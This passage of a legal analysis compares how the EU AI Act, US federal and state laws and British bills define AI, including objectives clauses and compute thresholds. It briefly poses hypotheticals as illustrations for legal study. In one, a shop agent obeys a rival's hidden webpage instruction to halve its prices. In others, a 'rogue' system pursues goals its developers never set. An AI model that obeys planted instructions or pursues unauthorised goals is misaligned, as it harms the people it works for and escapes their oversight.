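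On the blog Inside Privacy, lawyers at the firm Covington describe this distinction as "not wholly clear". The word "internal" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose the company built its assistant on a model like B's. The model's developers trained it to predict text and to earn a high reward, and neither formula refers to the company's documents. The aim of answering questions about those documents accurately might appear in a system prompt or a project plan, or exist only in the minds of the people who commissioned the assistant. It is then a narrower description of what the provider wants, and inspecting the software would not reveal it.

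The distinction works better for System A, the credit classifier. Its objective is to predict default with few errors, and its intended purpose is to help a bank assess loan applicants. An auditor would want to check both, because the system could achieve its objective on past borrowers and still serve its purpose badly, for instance if the bank started lending to people unlike those in its records.

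Neither concept covers the user's own aim. For example, a small lender may paste loan applications into B to get credit ratings, even though B's developer did not encode credit rating as an objective or advertise it as a purpose.

### Deleting the clause

One way to find out what the clause does is to remove it and look for a system whose legal status changes. Such a system would have to meet the other six elements but have no objectives at all, because the clause covers both explicit and implicit objectives, and every objective is one or the other.

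Such a system is hard to find because Recital 12 refers to objectives when it explains inference. The recital names two kinds of techniques that enable a system to infer: machine learning approaches, which "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which work from encoded knowledge or from a representation of "the task to be solved". By this description, any system built with machine learning has objectives, and any system built with logic- and knowledge-based approaches has at least a task. A system that meets the fifth element will therefore almost automatically meet the fourth, and Systems A, B and C are AI systems with or without the clause.

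Some less typical systems give the same result. A clustering program that sorts chemical compounds has an objective even though nobody specifies the groups in advance, because its developers chose a measure of similarity for it to optimise. An untrained neural network with random parameters has no training objective, but it fails the fifth element as the Commission reads it, because nobody used an AI technique to build it.

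A more serious objection is that the clause could exclude the systems regulators should worry about most. Weitzel makes this argument in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a review of one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A third of them mention objectives, though often in terms he considers too inclusive to mean anything. Citing a dictionary and the American law of agency, he takes an implicit objective to be one that an explicit objective suggests or implies. A rogue system's goals are unrelated or opposed to those people gave it, so on this reading it would have neither an explicit nor an implicit objective. The law would not cover such a system unless the clause were deleted.

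Weitzel's reading, which would make this a real change of status, is probably wrong. Under the Commission's guidelines, an unstated goal that shows in a system's behaviour is an implicit objective, and a rogue system's goal fits that description well. Even on Weitzel's narrower meaning, a system that acquired another goal would still have the training objective that its developers encoded. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so his reading remains possible, but a court would have to choose it over one that serves the Act's aims much better.

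Weitzel prefers NIST's wording, "a given set of objectives", because it does not say which objectives are proper. But that wording seems no safer. Nobody gave a rogue system its new goal, so its maker could use the word "given" to make the same argument.

### How the Commission excludes ordinary software

If the objectives clause excludes nothing, other words must keep ordinary software out of the Act. Recital 12 says the definition should not cover systems that use only rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically. The Commission lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition, all under the heading of inference. Its examples all have an objective that is easy to name:

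| Excluded group | Example | Evident objective | Commission's ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | A learned model that approximates cloud turbulence to speed up a weather forecast | A faster forecast | It can infer, but does not go beyond basic data processing; it improves computing performance, not a decision-making model |
| Basic data processing | A database search for last month's buyers of a product | Finding those buyers | It follows fixed human rules, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
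| Classical heuristics | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a preset formula | Winning | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction systems | Using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast | Predicting the temperature | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

Basic data processing also includes software that only describes data, tests hypotheses or draws charts. The Commission's example is a dashboard that displays total sales and regional averages without recommending how to sell more. The Commission excludes such software from the Act's definition of an AI system because it presents information and does not learn, reason or model.

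None of these systems is excluded for lacking an objective. The chess program, for example, has a very clear objective but is still outside the definition.

The Commission excludes some systems for reasons other than a lack of inference, although its heading suggests that this is the only reason. It accepts that the optimisation systems can infer, but excludes them because they do not go beyond basic data processing, and suggests that long-established use may be a sign of this. It excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, while accepting that some of them technically use machine learning. In practice, these two exclusions depend on how old, simple or capable a method is.

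The Commission probably needed these extra grounds because inference in the technical sense excludes so little. As Weitzel points out, a chart for converting cups to litres is a simple model, and software that uses it derives new information from old. He thinks Minecraft and Microsoft Word would both meet the Act's definition.

In principle, the autonomy requirement excludes a little more, since the Commission says it rules out systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement. But a program that produces an output by itself from data a person typed in is autonomous enough to qualify. Villalobos-Quesada finds it difficult to identify software that would fail this requirement, since all computer systems perform at least some operations automatically.

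The Commission considers what software is for when it lists exclusions, but it does so through exceptions to inference, not through the objectives clause. A learned model that approximates turbulence is outside the definition because it is used to speed up a calculation, while a similar model that predicts loan defaults is inside. A dashboard is outside only if its sole intended use is to describe data. Deleting the words "for explicit or implicit objectives" would not change these exceptions.

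The chess example also weakens the Act's agreement with the OECD. The OECD counts Deep Blue as AI because it could reason about how a game might continue. Like the program in the chess example, Deep Blue searched ahead and scored the positions it reached. The Commission's guidelines also list search and optimisation methods among the logic-based techniques that enable inference, so it is hard to see why a chess program's search should not count.

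### The dispute over regression

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, criticised the draft guidelines in February 2025, the day after they appeared. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) makes three points:

1. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression only as methods in mathematical optimisation. A regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is therefore still AI.
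2. The guidelines contradict recital 12. According to the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing because it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission describes systems that infer and yet do not go beyond basic data processing.
3. The Commission's reasons are strange. How long people have used a method should be irrelevant, and performance is a poor excuse for excluding machine learning.

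The second point is the most damaging, because a court would give more weight to the Act's recital than to the guidelines. The Commission still kept the disputed passages in the final version.

The first point could determine whether many credit scorecards count as AI. Much like ICCL, Villalobos-Quesada reads the passage as probably aimed at software that speeds up regression calculations, not at regression itself. Banks read it the other way. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026), written on behalf of about 2,500 German financial companies, takes the guidelines to explicitly exclude linear and logistic regression. The committee feared that the EU's AI Office was reconsidering this exclusion. It argued that people specify the structure of such models, anyone can trace the effect of each variable, and the results are reproducible.

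These are reasonable arguments for lighter regulation, but they have little support in Article 3(1), which makes adaptiveness optional and does not mention transparency. CDT Europe took the opposite side when the Commission consulted on separate guidelines for high-risk systems. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe argued that regressions used for credit scoring, insurance pricing or welfare decisions can seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

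The banks' paper is also useful evidence about the objectives clause. The banks had good reason to use any wording that might keep their scorecards outside the Act, but they wrote about human modelling, traceability and adaptiveness, and never suggested that a scorecard lacks an objective. Commentators have also paid little attention to the clause. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) gives objectives a single line and describes inference as "the term at the heart of the definition".

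The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, proposed a different approach before the guidelines appeared. European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024) records that it sent its proposal to the Commission in December 2024. The following February, European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) set out the three factors it would use:

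- how much data or specialist knowledge went into developing the system;
- how far the system creates know-how while it operates;
- how formally indeterminate its outputs are.

None of the three factors concerns objectives. All are matters of degree, so applying them means openly making the judgement about complexity that the Commission makes under the name of inference. They would still need a threshold, which might be just as contentious. ICCL had worried that the Commission's guidelines left out some machine learning, but the institute's speakers warned that they could wrongly treat simple tools such as spelling and grammar checkers as AI.

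Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* doubts that the uncertainty matters much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to a few kinds of use and the technology needed for them will often clearly be AI. The Commission also expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The uncertainty matters little for spelling checkers, but it does matter for credit scoring, because that is a high-risk use for which banks have long relied on simple statistics.

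### Reasons to keep the clause

The best reason to keep the clause is that the OECD's definition has it too. Recital 12 says the Act's definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, for the sake of legal certainty and wide acceptance. If the EU dropped the clause, a company that sold the same product in several countries would have to pay lawyers to check whether the difference mattered, even if it turned out not to. The benefit is limited, because the OECD and the Commission can use identical wording and still disagree about whether a particular system, such as a chess program, counts as AI.

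The clause could also prompt people to record what a system is for. Someone who works through the seven elements has to write down the system's objectives, and may notice that they differ from the purpose in the sales brochure. For System A, this could reveal that a bank had tested its classifier for accuracy but not for fairness to new kinds of applicant. However, the duty to keep records comes from other parts of the Act, not from the definition. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, as Weitzel notes, must disclose what they designed the model to optimise, and they would still have to do so without the clause.

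The phrase "explicit or implicit" stops a company from arguing that its model is not AI because nobody wrote down a goal for it. This protection is necessary only because the definition mentions objectives.

If the clause is kept, a judge who wants every phrase to have some effect may look for something it excludes, and Weitzel's reading is an example of what the judge might find. This risk is low as long as the Commission's broad account of implicit objectives prevails, and it is probably smaller than the harm of departing from the OECD's text.

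### The 2026 amendments and the first court cases

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendments appear to have left the definition of AI unchanged. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement powers for the AI Office. Cooley also mentions clarifications of scope, but these would not necessarily change the definition. Villalobos-Quesada's paper, published in September, still quotes the 2024 wording.

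The new deadlines, in 2027 and 2028, give banks more time before most of the duties that depend on the definition apply to their scorecards. They also make an early court ruling on regression less likely.

The Court of Justice has not yet settled what Article 3(1) of the AI Act means. The first case to invoke the Act came from a court in Sofia in November 2024 and concerned a mobile phone company's automated invoices. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists seventeen questions, several of them about the right to an explanation of automated decisions under Article 86. Four of the questions cite Article 3(1) of two consumer protection directives, not of the AI Act. The Sofia court sent a second request in the same dispute, but the Court of Justice dismissed it in December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official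 Journal of the European Union, 2026).

Another case from Sofia, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer to testing the definition of an AI system. An expert witness had used software to help prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending. The Sofia court asks whether a high-risk AI system can include a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". To answer, the judges might first have to decide whether such a program is an AI system. They could avoid the issue, because the relevant high-risk category covers systems intended for judicial authorities, and an expert witness is not a judicial authority. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks that neither this case nor the first Yettel case can yet succeed under Article 86.

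The Court is also considering a dispute about a system very similar to B. A Hungarian company, Like Company, objects to Google's Gemini chatbot using its news articles to answer questions. Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. He analysed the case under copyright law, which applies whether or not the software that copies an article counts as AI.

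## American and British texts after the OECD revision

American federal law did not change after the OECD's November 2023 revision. The U.S. Code still defines AI as a system that works "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (CounselStack legal database, August 2026 copy). Several American states, however, adopted the newer OECD phrase. In Britain, the government had already tried a definition without objectives, and a member of the House of Lords then proposed one that restored them.

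### One definition for two presidents

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 nine days before the OECD adopted its new text. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), repeats the 2020 definition in full. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and issued his own order, which gives AI "the meaning set forth in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3)" (govinfo), the same 2020 definition. In the handbook by Adams and colleagues, Nathan Walker counts six executive orders by the two presidents that used this definition between 2023 and 2025.

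Biden's order dealt with safety testing, discrimination and workers' interests, while Trump's was meant to remove policies he considered barriers to innovation. The same definition could serve both orders, despite their different aims, because little in either order depended on it. Biden's order placed its special reporting duties on a narrower class of powerful models, and Trump's called for an action plan.

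Biden's order also defined generative AI, which the 2020 Act does not mention. Walker found no other executive order that defined it. The order describes generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content such as text, images and video. "Input data" must mean the training data here, because a model asked for a poem does not emulate the request. The definition fits System B, the general-purpose chat model, and can be applied without identifying B's objectives.

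The order's definition of an AI model supports the generous reading of the 2020 text, under which people can supply the objectives while they use a system. Under that definition, a model produces outputs "from a given set of inputs". Readers would not take this to mean that the inputs must be fixed before the model runs. If "a given set" of inputs means whatever inputs the model receives, "a given set" of objectives can mean whatever objectives people supply. This argument has limited weight because Congress wrote the phrase about objectives and the White House wrote the phrase about inputs.

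The order also lists dangerous abilities that can make a model a "dual-use foundation model", including "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight". The phrase could equally describe a person using a model to escape oversight or a model escaping its developer's control. In the second case, the model would be pursuing something its developer had not chosen, but the order would still classify it as an AI model. The drafters therefore probably did not think that people had to define every objective an AI system pursues.

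### The defence definition stays in use

The federal government also kept using its older definition from the 2018 defence act, which consists of five alternatives. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, used it in memorandum M-25-21 on how agencies should adopt AI. Walker says the memorandum refers to the 2018 text "incorrectly", and he makes the same criticism of the Advancing American AI Act of 2022.

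"Incorrectly" seems too strong, at least for the 2022 act, because Congress may choose whichever definition it likes and has repealed neither. Walker's point about coordination is better, since an agency may have to follow an executive order that uses one definition and budget-office instructions that use the other. All three test systems meet both definitions on a generous reading, so the difference matters mainly in borderline cases. For example, the 2018 text can cover "a set of techniques" on its own, while the 2020 text covers only systems.

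Bills from 2026 continue to mix the definitions, sometimes unexpectedly. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) uses the civilian definition of 2020, as does S. 3952, a bill on voluntary AI standards before the U.S. Congress. An amendment on antitrust exemptions, submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June, uses the defence definition.

### Colorado copies the OECD

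Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the most prominent state law to use the OECD's new wording. It defined an AI system as any machine-based system that, "for any explicit or implicit objective", infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The legislature left out the OECD's second sentence, about autonomy and adaptiveness, and changed the plural "objectives" to "any" objective.

Like "given," "any" has two meanings. If it means some objective or other, System A, the credit classifier, qualifies because it predicts default. If it means every objective, a system qualifies only if it could serve whatever aim people gave it. System B might come close to that, but A would not. A court would surely choose the first meaning, because the second would be absurd in a law about lending and hiring. Under the first meaning, B is an AI system regardless of who chose its objectives, and the clause excludes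 almost nothing.

The legislature used other provisions to narrow the law. The main duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Rumman Chowdhury's handbook entry lists calculators, spell-checkers and video games among the technologies that the act excluded unless they made such decisions. In *Defining "AI"*, a presentation for the state's AI task force, University of Colorado law professor Kaminski said that legal definitions of AI are often broad and that "the gatekeeping happens in other parts of the law". She added that lawmakers had mostly pictured an automated decision-maker, and often "shoehorned in" general-purpose AI afterwards.

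The act never took effect. The state postponed it, and Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad support from both parties. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government that the act's obligations went too far. Chowdhury also records industry complaints about the act's breadth and ambiguity, but none about the objectives clause, so the repeal is poor evidence that the OECD's wording failed.

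### What replaced it

The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI systems. The term covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The definition does not mention objectives or inference. The law's duties apply when the technology materially influences a decision in one of seven areas, including employment, housing, lending and health care. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

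The law clearly covers System A because it scores loan applicants. It no longer matters whether people or an algorithm chose the variables, so both scorecards that Poretschkin describes would qualify. A developer might avoid coverage by putting the hand-built scorecard in a spreadsheet, since the law excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

The law excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language, but only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision, and its use policy prohibits such use. If a small lender pastes loan applications into System B and relies on its ratings, this exclusion seems not to apply, because the lender intends to use B for lending. The lender then has to tell applicants about the technology and, if it refuses a loan, explain what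 part the technology played.

B's developer has to give the lender information only if somebody marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology to influence such decisions. Colorado's new law handles the small lender better than the European Commission's 2021 draft did, because it places duties on the person who turns a general tool into a lending tool and does not require the developer to prepare for every possible use. But the lender may find its duties hard to meet if the developer does not have to give it information.

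The law mostly does not cover System C, the shop agent. Advertising and marketing are not consequential decisions, and the prices of ordinary goods fall within none of the seven areas. If C also screened the shop's job applicants, the law would cover that screening.

Purpose still matters under the new law, but it is now the purpose of the people involved. A court would ask what someone advertised, configured or intended the technology to do. For the chatbot exclusion, that person need not be the provider, whereas the "intended purpose" in the EU's AI Act is the provider's.

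### Texas and California

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, defines an AI system in practically the same words as the sentence that Colorado repealed, including "any explicit or implicit objective". The definition covers a system whatever its objective, but several of the Act's prohibitions depend on what a person meant to do, such as the ban on deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

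California adopted a common definition of AI for several of its legal codes in 2024. It covers a system that "can, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer" how to generate outputs. This combines the OECD's new phrase with the "can" from its old one, so the test is again what the system can do. California's definition also has no list of outputs, so it doesn't matter whether a limerick counts as a prediction. System B clearly meets both states' definitions.

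### Two federal bills from 2026

In April 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would leave the 2020 definition of AI unchanged and define an "artificial intelligence system" as software or another tool that runs wholly or partly on machine learning or other forms of AI. The new definition would exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. B would therefore be an AI system in a chat window, but it might not be one as a writing assistant inside a word processor, even if it received the same instruction in both places.

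Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a more ambitious discussion draft in June. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes it as a nearly all-encompassing federal framework that would let federal law override state AI regulation for three years. The draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), defines AI with four of the five alternatives from the 2018 defence act. It omits the fifth, which covers systems that act rationally and achieve goals, and does not explain why.

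The goal-based alternative seems to have been redundant, like the objectives clause in the EU's AI Act. It is hard to find a system that would lose its status as AI without it. A program that plans delivery routes without any machine learning could still qualify under the second alternative, which covers tasks that require human-like planning. System C still meets the first and third alternatives.

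Elsewhere, the same draft would keep the 2020 definition, which refers to "human-defined objectives", and amend it only to define "AI" as well as "artificial intelligence". It would place a new Center for AI Standards and Innovation under the 2020 Act, so the center would evaluate AI as that act defines it. The draft's duties for developers would rest on a separate definition that does not mention goals.

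This could matter because another House bill, H.R. 5388, would have Congress find that AI has no universal legal definition and that any federal law overriding state AI laws should define its scope precisely, according to the text on congress.wiki. The June draft reduces the difficulty because its section on state laws concerns the development of AI *models*, which it defines as the parameters that training produces. A court applying that section might therefore never need to choose between the two definitions of AI.

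### Walker's redraft

Neither bill would make the changes that Walker recommends. He criticises the 2020 text for omitting the word "generate", assuming that people define the objectives, and not mentioning that systems vary in autonomy and can adapt after release. He also wants it to distinguish general-purpose AI from tools for a single sector.

In Walker's redraft, an AI system serves "a given set of direct or indirect human-defined objectives". The redraft also adds generating to predicting, recommending and deciding as ways the system can affect its surroundings. He ends by stating that AI systems operate with varying autonomy and adaptivity, and may include general-purpose and narrow applications. Walker wants Congress to align the federal definition with the OECD's current one, but his wording on objectives is closer to the OECD's 2019 text because it keeps "given set" and "human-defined".

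System B easily meets the definition. The user's request is a direct human-defined objective, "generate" covers whatever B writes, and the final sentence makes it very hard to argue that a general-purpose model is not AI. B's tendency to write long answers is less clearly a human-defined objective, because the raters who caused it never defined length as a goal, but the user's request is enough for B to qualify.

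System C is a harder test of the new words. The shopkeeper's order to raise sales is a direct objective, and the orders that C then writes for its advertising agent are presumably indirect ones. But in "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", the word "indirect" describes the objectives, which must still be human-defined. C's maker could argue that an objective C invented fails that requirement, however indirect it is. Walker surely means objectives that people define directly or indirectly, and a statute could use those words.

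Suppose also that a rival shop hides an instruction on its website telling any agent that reads the page to halve its own prices, and C obeys. A human defined that objective, though not one the shopkeeper had authorised. The redraft does not specify which humans count, so C remains an AI system while it follows the rival's instruction. That is the right result for the law's scope, but it does less for human responsibility, which is Walker's reason for valuing "human-defined". The term identifies the rival but does not cover what the shopkeeper or C's developer should have done.

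C may meet the definition without the redraft. The 2020 text requires only that a system *can* produce outputs for some set of human-defined objectives, and C can do that for the shopkeeper's objectives. The addition would matter if a court decided that people had to define every objective, which courts have not done, or if somebody built an agent that took no instructions from anyone.

However, another part of Walker's redraft may cover machines that the 2020 text excludes. The 2020 text covers only predictions, recommendations and decisions, which excludes Scherer's stamping machine. Under Walker's first sentence, a system qualifies if it can "generate" outputs that influence a physical environment, and a stamping machine arguably does that for an objective its owner chose. The next sentence, about perceiving environments and using model inference, might still exclude the machine, but only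 if a court reads that sentence as a condition rather than a description. The OECD definition avoids this problem because it has "infers" in its main sentence.

The OECD's decision to drop the reference to humans looks safer for a law that imposes duties. A regulator would particularly want to reach a system whose aim nobody can trace to a person, and under the OECD's text the source of the aim does not matter. Walker is right that a law should make clear that people are responsible, but stating who must test, monitor and answer for a system does that better than a definition that mentions humans without saying which ones.

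Amending the 2020 definition might not change the laws that already refer to it. American courts generally treat a reference to a particular section of a statute as if the legislature had copied that section as it read at the time, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* in 2019. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the phrase "human-defined objectives" could therefore remain in force in those laws after Congress removed it from the Code.

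### Britain defines AI without goals

In March 2023, eight months before the OECD's revision, the British government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, and did not mention goals. A system is adaptive if developers have trained it, once or continually, to find patterns in data that people often cannot easily see. It may then make kinds of inference that its programmers did not foresee. A system is autonomous if it can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control.

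The government chose these characteristics because they cause problems for regulators. Adaptivity makes a system's results hard to explain, and autonomy makes it hard to decide who is responsible for them. The white paper pointed to systems that can take actions that nobody specifically intended, which almost reverses the OECD's 2019 description of systems whose objectives people define.

C fits this description best, since it decides on price changes the shopkeeper did not order. B is clearly adaptive because it can perform tasks its developers never planned for, but it has less autonomy when it only answers a user's questions. A is adaptive in the white paper's sense even if its weights stay fixed after training, but it has little autonomy if a clerk makes the final decision on each loan. The white paper set no minimum for either characteristic. This vagueness was tolerable in a policy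 paper that set out general principles for existing regulators to apply, but a company could not easily use the paper to find out whether it was breaking the law.

### Lord Holmes brings back the "specific objective"

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill in November 2023. Such bills come from individual legislators rather than the government, and seldom become law without the government's help. The bill lapsed before the 2024 general election, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised its own legislation on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

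Holmes took the main sentence of his definition from the British investment-screening rules of 2021, including the words "with a view to achieving a specific objective", rather than from the white paper or the OECD. The government consulted in 2025 on changes to those rules, including the part on AI. His bill adds that AI includes generative AI, which it describes as "deep or large language models" that can generate text and other content based on their training data.

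The term "specific objective" matters more in the bill than in the investment rules it came from. A list of three purposes is the main limit on the scope of those rules. The bill would create a general AI regulator and place duties on businesses that develop or use AI, but it has no such list, so its scope would depend more on the meaning of "specific objective".

System B is AI under the bill because the second sentence names large language models. C is built on one, so it should qualify too. What the second sentence implies about the first is harder to judge. Other drafters also had to bring generative AI into an existing definition, and their methods suggest different views of what that definition already covered:

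| Text | How it brings in generative AI | What this suggests about the main definition |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Defines it separately as a class of AI models | It already covered generative AI |
| Colorado's act, 2024 | Lists "content" among the outputs | Generative AI is an ordinary case |
| Walker's redraft, 2026 | Adds the verb "generate" | People could misread the older wording |
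| Holmes's bill, 2023 and 2025 | Adds a sentence saying that AI includes it | Unclear |

In a British statute, "includes" can either confirm that a definition covers something or extend the definition to cover it. If Holmes meant to confirm, a large language model already satisfies "a specific objective", presumably because each user supplies one or because the technology can be used to build products that have one. If he meant to extend, the main sentence alone does not cover B, and the strict reading of "specific objective" is correct for everything the second sentence does not mention.

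A robot that learned from video and carries out whatever household task its owner points to has no single specific objective. It also produces movements instead of text, so the added sentence might not cover it. Its maker could argue that the robot is not AI, because Holmes would not have needed to name generative AI if the main definition reached general-purpose systems. A judge could reject this argument by treating the added sentence as a precaution. Still, the sentence strengthens the maker's case, and the drafter could have avoided the problem by deleting "specific" or by stating that the added sentence does not limit the main definition.

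## Definitions by generality, capability and training compute

A law can cover general-purpose models without mentioning objectives by describing how many tasks a model performs, how well it performs them, or how much computation its developer used to train it. These definitions usually identify a class of powerful models within a wider law rather than define AI as a whole. They exclude System A, the credit classifier, and treat System B, the general-purpose chat model, as the typical case.

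### Tasks that nobody trained the model for

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. They defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the training data itself, as in next-token prediction. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as a base for other products.

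Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offered European legislators a different test. Their definition covers a system that can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, or that people can adapt to do so, including some "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". The developer of a fixed-purpose system chooses its tasks before training it, whereas people choose a general-purpose system's tasks after it is trained. Gutierrez and colleagues used this later choice of tasks to define the category, although on a strict reading of the objectives clause it was the reason to doubt that GPT-3 was AI.

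They considered measuring generality by a system's abilities, the sectors of the economy it serves, its tasks or its outputs, and chose tasks. An image classifier, for example, might be used in hospitals, farms and factories but still perform only one task. They thought the Slovenian draft of the AI Act was wrong to describe general-purpose systems by functions such as image recognition and translation, since many fixed-purpose products also perform them. They also separated generality from capability, because a system can be excellent at a single task, as a Go program can be, or perform many tasks badly.

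The weak point of their test is the phrase about training. Nobody specifically trained GPT-3 to translate, but developers now deliberately train chat models on translation, coding, summarising and many other tasks. The more tasks a developer trains for, the fewer remain that can show the model is general. B would still pass, because users keep making new requests that developers did not train for, but a regulator would have to find such a request and decide whether it was distinct from the tasks in the training data.

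One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. It counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as general-purpose, but DeepMind trained MuZero separately on each game. The training method is general, but each trained network plays only one game.

### The EU's general-purpose AI model

Article 3(63) of the AI Act avoids this difficulty because its definition applies whether the developer trained the model for particular tasks or the model learned them incidentally. A general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different products. The Act mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data as a typical feature, not a condition. It excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

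"Significant", "competently" and "wide range" are all matters of degree, and a company needs to know whether it has legal duties. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decided that it could not list the capabilities or tasks that make a model general. It offered an indicator that is easier to check. A model probably qualifies if it meets both of these conditions:

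- its training compute exceeds $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication;
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission put language first because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It based the compute threshold on recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and large training sets as general. Its training compute estimates for eight models, most with between 600 million and 2.6 billion parameters, ranged from $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{23}$. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the threshold in the consultation draft was $10^{22}$. The Commission raised it because the models below $10^{23}$ in its earlier sample came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider these models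 representative of those the Act was aimed at.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines include several exceptions. A model that used $10^{24}$ operations to learn to transcribe speech meets both conditions, since it outputs text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute fails the output condition and is also narrow. The Commission is slightly careless with one example, an image upscaler, which it treats as meeting the indicator even though the upscaler's input is an image, not text. The upscaler is still not general-purpose, because upscaling is a narrow task.

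The chess model has a very clear fixed objective, so it easily counts as AI under the objectives clause, but it falls outside Article 3(63) because it performs only one task. System A is even further from meeting that definition. Fitting a scorecard with ten variables to 150,000 borrowers, with a hundred passes through the data, might take a billion operations, which is a hundred-trillionth of the Commission's threshold.

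B's developer must document the model and give the documentation to companies that build products on it. A bank that turns B into a loan-scoring product can therefore get information that the 2021 draft would not have guaranteed. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, but those tasks no longer determine whether the developer has duties. The bank would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which would be an unusually large amount of training for a lender.

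### Systemic risk above $10^{25}$

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have further duties, including testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold, and may try to show that the model is not among the most advanced. Safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that the model still poses.

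The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and training compute.

If a definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, the standard rises as the field advances. A model that matched the best of 2024 might not count as having high-impact capabilities if its developer released it in 2026, even though it could do just as much damage. This makes sense if the aim is to watch for new dangers at the frontier, but not if it is to control any model that can, say, help someone attack a power grid.

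### The American thresholds

President Biden's order of October 2023 combined several of these approaches in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards that stopped users from reaching those abilities.

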